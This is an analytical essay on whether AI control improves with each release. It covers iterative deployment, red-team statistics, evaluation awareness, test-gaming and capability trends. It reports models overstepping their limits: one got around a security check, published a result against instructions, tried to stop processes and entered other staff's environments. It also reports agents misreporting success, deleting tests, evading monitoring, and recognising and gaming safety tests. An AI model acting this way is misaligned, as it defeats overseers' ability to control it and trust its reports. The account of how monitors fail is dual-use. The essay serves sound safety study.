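A change of government explains much of the American turn. The Biden administration signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration refused to sign the one in Paris a few weeks after taking office. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, notes that the security passage in the Delhi declaration closely matches the Trump administration's positions.

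A change of leadership cannot explain the shift in France or India. Emmanuel Macron was president both when France signed the Bletchley Declaration and when it hosted the Paris summit. Narendra Modi's government signed the ministers' warning about models that evade oversight, then left the subject out of its own summit's declaration less than two years later.

Enthusiasm for AI's benefits does not fully explain the shift either, because the Bletchley declaration opened with it. By the Paris summit, though, governments had begun competing for a share of those benefits. France had its €109 billion, and India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years of the Delhi summit. A host that wants AI companies to build data centres has little reason to spend a summit asking whether they can control their products. This is a guess about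 motives, and Singh gave a different explanation, that nothing terrible had happened. The two are compatible, since it is easier to concentrate on investment when the danger has not materialised.

Incidents best explain why governments returned to the subject. The United States had the same president and the same dislike of regulation in September 2026 as in February, but in between, its leading companies had disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models. The accord's clause about hacking describes almost exactly what had gone wrong. Warnings from within the companies probably helped too, since more than a thousand employees had asked Washington in July for ways to slow AI down. Governments can act on warnings alone, as they did at Bletchley, when there had been no comparable incident.

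If governments rely on incidents to prompt action, they act late and prepare for the failure they have just seen. That may be good enough for accidents that people can contain, but after a permanent loss of control, governments would have no chance to correct their approach. Gradual dependence on AI may never produce an incident. None of the summit declarations deals with it directly, although the usage statistics that companies promised in Delhi could help researchers notice it.

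## Why would control grow with each release?

Developers who rely on testing also learn from incidents, but they hope the incidents happen early, while models are too weak to do much damage. They hope to use each incident to make the next model easier to control. If this works, the amount of attention governments or the public give the risk matters less.

### One leap or many steps

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to arrive in one jump. OpenAI explains in its safety statement that, on that view, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the current one is the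 best available guide to the next, and developers learn more about it when people use it than when it stays in the laboratory. OpenAI calls its release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected a sudden jump saw it as bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

Its example of the older caution is the language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. GPT-2 looks harmless today, and even then it made basic mistakes, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water.

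OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 differed less from its current approach than the company suggests. In May 2019 it released a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 and gave the biggest versions to outside researchers, which it called staged release. It published the full model nine months after the first announcement, and *GPT-2 1.5B release* lists what it had learned by then. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step seemed to add little danger. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

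In 2019 OpenAI was already releasing GPT-2 in steps and studying each step before taking the next. The company has since changed how much evidence of danger it wants before it holds a model back. Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, objected to this change, saying that OpenAI now seemed to demand incontrovertible proof. With GPT-2, OpenAI also tested only whether people would misuse the model, and nobody thought it might escape their control.

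Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested in April 2023 that the steps between releases could be much smaller. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Brockman wants AI to have "early and frequent contact with reality" and proposes releasing successive snapshots from a single training run instead of occasional major upgrades. When less changes between versions, developers can learn more about the next version from the last one.

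### The cycle

Iterative deployment has six steps:

1. Developers test the model before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes both fixed tests for known risks and adversarial audits, which are deliberate attempts to bring out misaligned behaviour.
2. They let a few people use it, such as their own staff. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model moves from contained research environments to closely monitored use inside the company, and only then to the public.
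3. They monitor what it does, and keep the means to pause it or go back to an older version.
4. They look for failures that the tests missed.
5. They turn those failures into new tests, and change the model's training or the safeguards around it.
6. They test again and, if the results are good enough, give more people access.

Developers then run the next model through every test written in response to earlier models' failures, and they start with better safeguards. A company that had never released a model would lack both those tests and those safeguards.

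In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

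OpenAI also uses several safeguards at once, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. Real safeguards probably share some weaknesses, so more would get through, but several imperfect safeguards can still be much better than one.

None of this guarantees that control will grow, because a new model also brings new faults. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults, developers fix half of the existing faults before each release, and each new model's abilities add 20. The total falls to 70, then 55, and eventually settles near 40. If new abilities add 60 faults each time, the total rises to 110, then 115, even though developers still fix half. These numbers are invented and real faults differ in severity, but control can grow only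 if developers remove danger faster than new capabilities add it.

### Faults that nobody predicted

The best reason to learn from use is that theory is weak. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He concludes that, for now, being able to check alignment by experiment is arguably even more important than the techniques for aligning models.

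Use also reveals rare faults because it produces so many messages. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 messages, a test of 1,000 messages has about a 1% chance of catching it. A limited release that produces a million messages should contain about ten cases, though someone still has to notice them.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to test a new model on past conversations. Researchers take recent conversations from users who allow it and remove identifying details. They delete the old model's last reply, have the new model write its own, and count how often the new replies show unwanted behaviour.

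The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, they recorded predictions of how often it would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. They made similar predictions for earlier models in hindsight. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, they might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. On the behaviours whose frequency changed most between models, the method did much better than OpenAI's usual difficult test questions, and better than assuming nothing would change.

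It would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in this traffic. A model had been using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behavior did little harm, but probably no one would have written a test for it in advance. It appeared when the newer model was given old conversations, even though the older model had not behaved that way in them.

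The method has another advantage over artificial tests, which models often recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. But the simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a serious attempt to escape control might well be rarer than that. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare dangers, although good results from those tests are harder to interpret.

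### Can better models help to control others?

Even a good testing cycle would fail if models became too capable for people to check. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by using methods that improve as models do. It has shown that criticism written by AI helps people notice flaws in a model's answers, and it has used GPT-4 to help moderate content. It also thinks future AI might make formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) practical on a scale people could never manage.

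By August 2026, AI models were doing much of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. No team of people could read that much output, so human oversight on this scale already depends on AI.

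Pachocki adds that advances in safety have tended to come with advances in capability. His main example is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers could not do this until they had built models that reasoned this way. If they had stopped AI development earlier to perfect safety, they would not have had one of the field's most useful tools.

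The same example also shows how a tool can become less effective over time. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because models have become better at manipulating their reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it down. OpenAI concedes in its statement that nobody has yet proved that more intelligence can be used to align superintelligence. An AI monitor might also share the blind spots of the model it monitors, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways.

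### The long-running model

OpenAI's best recent evidence comes from a model it built to work alone for very long periods. After the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

When earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and returned to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way to act outside the environment meant to contain it. In one case, staff told it to report a result only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to publish their results, and it did so. In another, it looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and openly wrote that it was doing so.

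OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Many of its safeguards judged one action at a time, and a long series of acceptable actions could still add up to something nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, because forgetting them had been part of the problem.
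- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done and to intervene.

To check the monitoring, OpenAI ran the model again in re-created versions of a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July, it had seen no further serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

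The case supports the argument for learning from use, because limited use exposed a real fault that the tests had missed. The company then stopped, and people suffered little harm. Waiting for a theory of long-running models would probably have taken much longer.

The replay is weaker evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it re-created or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that the model would not necessarily repeat an action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. Some of the improvement could therefore be luck. The replay also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

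The label "low severity" may also be misleading. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. These actions did little damage, but a developer who wants to learn from near misses should consider what the model attempted as well as what it achieved.

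OpenAI also could not completely undo the unauthorised publication. It withdrew the result quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. An Anthropic model that an outside company was testing on the same benchmark had also adopted the method, and credited the original. The method was harmless and arguably useful, but if OpenAI's model had published something dangerous, pausing it afterwards would not have helped much.

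The lessons also did not reach all of the company's work. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month that OpenAI published its account. In August, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring.

### Seat belts and slow adoption

In *Superagency*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and journalist Greg Beato make a broader version of the argument. The book's introduction, which appeared as *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, applies OpenAI's term "iterative deployment" to society as a whole. Hoffman and Beato want billions of people to try AI for themselves and correct its course as they go, because experts and regulators cannot design the future in advance. For OpenAI, the cycle is mainly meant to teach developers how to build the next model, but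 Hoffman and Beato care at least as much about what everyone else learns.

Hoffman's favourite comparison for AI is the car. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he said that people put cars on the road, saw what happened, and then required seat belts over the industry's objections. He thinks regulators should likewise respond mainly to what AI actually does, while guarding from the start against extreme dangers such as terrorists using it. He is also wary of publishing model weights, which is consistent with this approach because a developer cannot recall them.

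Hoffman was an early funder of OpenAI, sat on its board until 2023 and is on Microsoft's board. He answers that he is involved because he believes in the technology's benefits, which may be true but does not remove the incentive. His examples weaken the argument more than the incentive does. Manufacturers resisted seat belts, so learning that cars were dangerous was not enough to make them safer. He also says that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press. Humanity recovered from both, but it could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

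The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly hopeful, but for different reasons. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, because organisations must change how they work before they can make much use of it. In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that AI must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation, as with self-driving cars, which took decades.

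Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with OpenAI about where control comes from. OpenAI expects AI to transform the world within a few years and says that controlling superintelligence needs more technical work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, according to a summary by Velikov. They rely more on familiar engineering methods, such as audits, fail-safes and giving a system no more access than it needs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue for spreading defences across society because a single chokepoint is brittle. A developer's decision to hold back a model is one such chokepoint.

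Their reasoning applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. For example, the long-running model caused trouble inside OpenAI before any customer had it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes applying the cycle to safety rules. Risk management took decades to mature in other industries, and he thinks AI is moving too fast for that, so he wants companies to adopt rough commitments now and keep revising them. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. His proposal is better than having no rules until the science is settled, but a company that can revise its rules every year can also weaken them when they become inconvenient.

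### Five premises

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, grants that OpenAI's statement is strong given its assumptions, several of which he strongly disputes. The conclusion that control grows with each release depends on five of them:

1. Progress is gradual, so each model resembles the one before it.
2. Tests and early use reveal the failures that matter.
3. Those failures are survivable, so that people are still able to correct them.
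4. Fixes carry over to the next model.
5. Developers wait until the fixes work before they go further.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 59%. The real figure could be higher because the premises are probably not independent, since a sudden jump in capability would make it harder both to find failures and to reuse old fixes. Testing would still be worthwhile if one premise were false, because fixing some faults is better than fixing none, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that control will keep growing.

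OpenAI itself doubts several of these premises. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with models increasingly driving their own development. Progress could still be gradual if the jumps consist of many small steps, but developers would have less time to learn from each step.

OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment research blog, calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and says that nobody should deploy one without being able to "robustly align and control" it. OpenAI would not, then, release a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Its statement suggests keeping very risky models in controlled settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools that the models develop. But developers would still need to know that they could control a superintelligence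 before deploying it, and most of their evidence would come from weaker systems.

The third premise therefore depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI warns in its safety statement that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This concession is important because the reason for releasing today's model was that developers would learn from it how to make the next one safe.

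OpenAI has given some evidence for the fifth premise. It paused the long-running model, and later slowed its training while improving its safeguards. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. But the companies are still racing one another, and each loses time by waiting. Pachocki wrote that month that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on the framework to put this into practice.

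## What does passing a stress test prove?

The case for iterative deployment assumes that tests and early use reveal the failures that matter. Failing a test shows that a model has a fault, but a model that passes may still have one that did not appear this time. How much a pass should reassure developers depends first on how often they tried to make the fault appear.

### Ten thousand clean runs

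If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher, so after *n* runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper.

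If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. A model that passed all 10,000 runs could therefore still fail 30,000 times if people used it 100 million times.

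That is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. But to lower the limit to one failure, testers would need 300 million clean runs, three times the number of uses they wanted to make safe.

Tests catch common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass 95% of the time. Showing that a new model is better than the last one takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

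The rule of three treats each run as a random sample, but stress testers look for weak points. If skilled testers find nothing, that is stronger evidence of safety than the same number of clean random runs. In Kaur's invented example, a testing campaign catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. If the testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, one clean campaign lowers that to 10%, and a second, run from scratch by other people, lowers it to about 1%.

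This is a good answer to the rule of three, but somebody has to establish the 90% figure by running the same campaign against a model known to have the fault. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them.

### Independence

Ten thousand prompts are rarely 10,000 independent trials. Test writers tend to produce many variations on each template, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's responses to them. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the limit in the example rises from 30,000 failures to about 100,000.

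Independence matters even more to developers who rely on several safeguards. Suppose each of three safeguards passes 10,000 tests. Multiplying their limits suggests that all three would fail at once no more than once in 37 billion attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 formula that does not assume independent failures and gives a limit of one in 10,000, the same limit that 30,000 clean tests of the whole system would give. Nearly all of the apparent safety comes from assuming independence, which the tests did not check.

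### Similarity to real use

The limit also applies only to the kinds of situations testers tried. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Some of this gap is intentional, because the test sets imitate attackers. Kaur accepts that they may do this well, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

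Real conversations are a better source of tests, though not a perfect one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report one large error from OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would present calculations in its web browser as searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but after release it did so in 35.2, or 21 times as often. They attribute most of the error to differences between their replay system and the real product.

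### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that has it might behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Some models wrongly concluded this in tests this year that led to real break-ins. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. They conclude that it has become harder to test models reliably before release and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

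In the broadest recent measurement, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three American companies' families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, in which the top score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

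Those scores measure what models can do when asked. Williams and colleagues also checked how often GPT-5.2, without being asked, reasoned privately about how people were grading or overseeing it. It did so in 62% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Models can become more aware during training that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

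Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always say in its written reasoning when it thought it was being tested. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore used an AI investigator to examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the audit records, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice it made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether the choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. The criticism is fair, because without that information readers cannot tell which way to correct the audit results.

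In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of the natural fear that models behave well for testers and badly for everyone else. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect, and the right and wrong descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for.

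So a test can be too harsh as well as too lenient. A pass is still hard to interpret, because a model that correctly guesses the test's purpose may pass for that reason alone.

Other research also separates noticing a test from acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Drawing on experiments with 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A high recognition score is a reason to doubt a test result but does not show that the result is wrong.

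### Removing a fault or hiding it

In iterative deployment, developers turn failures into new tests and train the model until it passes them. The model can pass because training removed whatever caused the failure, or because training taught it not to fail in situations that look like the test.

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of programming tasks, and developers try two fixes. Each reduces cheating to 3% on their test. With the first fix, cheating on real tasks also falls to 3%, but with the second it stays at 30%. Developers who compare only test scores have no reason to prefer the first fix, and if the second is cheaper, even honest developers will probably choose it.

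One way to tell them apart is to keep the task the same and change whether the model thinks someone is measuring its behaviour. In November, peralice (2026) did this with two Anthropic models in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The task deliberately included a tempting shortcut. In some runs, peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

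| | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, line added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Training appears to have reduced Fable 5.2's visible cheating more than its underlying tendency to cheat. On an ordinary test, the model would look like clear progress. It cheated about 10% of the time across a larger set of traps that peralice's organisation is developing, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. But if training had removed the tendency altogether, the added line should have made little difference. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a normal programming task that had an accidental weakness, and it seemed to overstate its results about as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

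The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used only one trap and one example of a normal task, and it does not show what in Anthropic's training produced the difference. Fable 5.2 may also have been following a hint rather than hiding something, since the added line may have indicated to it that shortcuts were unwelcome, much as naming the objective changed behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's study. But real users seldom give that hint, so under either explanation a test that includes it would make the model look more honest than it is.

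Training against known failures can also work. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI found that improving the model on tests built from those incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. OpenAI stresses that such tests should match the variety and length of real tasks. This is a company's account of its own model, but it is evidence about real use, where the two kinds of fix differ.

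### How much can better methods help?

Keeping some tests secret is a simple precaution, and Kaur wants independent bodies to hold them. Secrecy stops developers from training a model on the exact questions, deliberately or by accident, but it does much less to prevent evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 98.9% and 99.5% of the records in two of OpenAI's private test sets as tests when asked to classify them, hardly less than for public ones. It relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions, which new tests can share with old ones.

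More realistic tests solve more of the problem. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to agents, and had a second AI model simulate the computer systems involved, so that a new model could work on the tasks without affecting anything real. They then asked another model to tell the simulation from the original. When the simulating model had little information, its output passed as real 11.6% of the time. When it could use the original record, the matching version of the code, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to network services, its output passed 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

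This is impressive for familiar work, but a simulation can miss very rare failures. Old conversations may also fail to reveal dangers that arise only when people give a new model new powers.

Examining a model's internals is the most direct way to find out whether a fault is gone or only hidden. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic researchers examined Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of internal activity that had become stronger during alignment training, several of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests had apparently depended on recognising that it was being tested, although suppressing a model's sense that something is suspicious might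 also make it less careful in general.

A cleaner check starts with a model whose true behaviour researchers already know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows the method can work on a fault that researchers planted. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find, and outside researchers usually lack the necessary access to the most capable models.

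The available detectors are also imprecise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined, but it reports only that the detectors scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

Monitoring AI systems in real use avoids the question of whether a test is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the independent research organisation Transluce, covered 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%, though some sessions may have involved both. One agent deleted a software test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set.

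Failures this common give developers plenty to learn from, and people can usually repair the damage. Monitoring is much less useful against an irreversible failure, unless the monitor blocks the action before it happens, which is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for Britain's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

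Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to call a doubtful result a pass. One declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable. The refusal was probably more useful than a favourable score would have been.

Outsiders do have poorer evidence, though. OpenAI acknowledges that they generally cannot see real users' conversations, which are private and are also the most informative data. Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. Their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Amodei's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees could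 make a large difference if it includes a way to test models on private conversations without exposing the people who wrote them.

### What a company can claim

Companies use test results as the main evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case creates false confidence when its conclusion is stronger than its evidence. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

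In the established process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. A company that sees its test results before deciding what counts as good enough can justify almost any release to itself. Their example of a safety goal from risk management is "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Ten thousand clean runs cannot show that a system meets this goal, since they are compatible with thousands of later failures. The company would need separate evidence that people could contain a failure.

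Readers often cannot tell how strong the evidence is. Kaur looked at nine public documents in which AI companies reported on safety and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials. Even exact numbers can leave out how often an answer is harmful, which is what matters to users. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led its Claude 2 model to produce something more harmful than a refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, so nobody can work out what share of its 1,640 answers was harmful.

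Kaur wants companies to report an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a clean record. After 520 independent prompts and no failures, a company could say that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below one in 174. If a danger is too rare for any affordable test to rule out, Kaur thinks the company should say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

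## Do lessons from one model carry over to the next?

Even a company that tests a model thoroughly learns mostly about that model. Developers who release AI in steps hope to learn about the next one too. This works only if progress is gradual enough that the next model resembles the current one, people survive the failures they learn from, and fixes that work on one model keep working on its successor.

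### How fast is gradual?

OpenAI's case for learning through release depends on AI progress being "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* as one author's opinion. The essay points out that forecasters use "continuous" for progress that follows the existing trend, which may be very fast. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the change to begin within a few years. Even if developers predict this correctly, they could have too little time to fix what goes wrong.

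The best-known measure of how fast AI models are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do by themselves. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

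Suppose developers need six months to find a fault, fix it and confirm that the fix works. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2.

The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, or about three days of a person's work. If the trend continues, developers who find a fault in a 27-hour model will be relying on the fix about six months later in an 86-hour model, which can do more than two weeks of a person's work. If the next model takes a year instead, its horizon will be ten times the first model's.

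The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one other bias, that METR may have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks.

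A model with 3.2 times the time horizon of another is not necessarily 3.2 times as capable. Fithian (2026) tested this relationship in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length rises from two minutes to 30. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so the recent doublings have been above the two-to-30-minute range.

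*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a stronger objection, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about research inside the companies. Naam looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes, and it grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If this is the right measure, developers have more time than METR's trend suggests. But the 80% measure is a better guide to what an employer can delegate than to what could go wrong. An employer may need a model to succeed 80% of the time, but a model that got round its safeguards in half its attempts would already be a serious problem.

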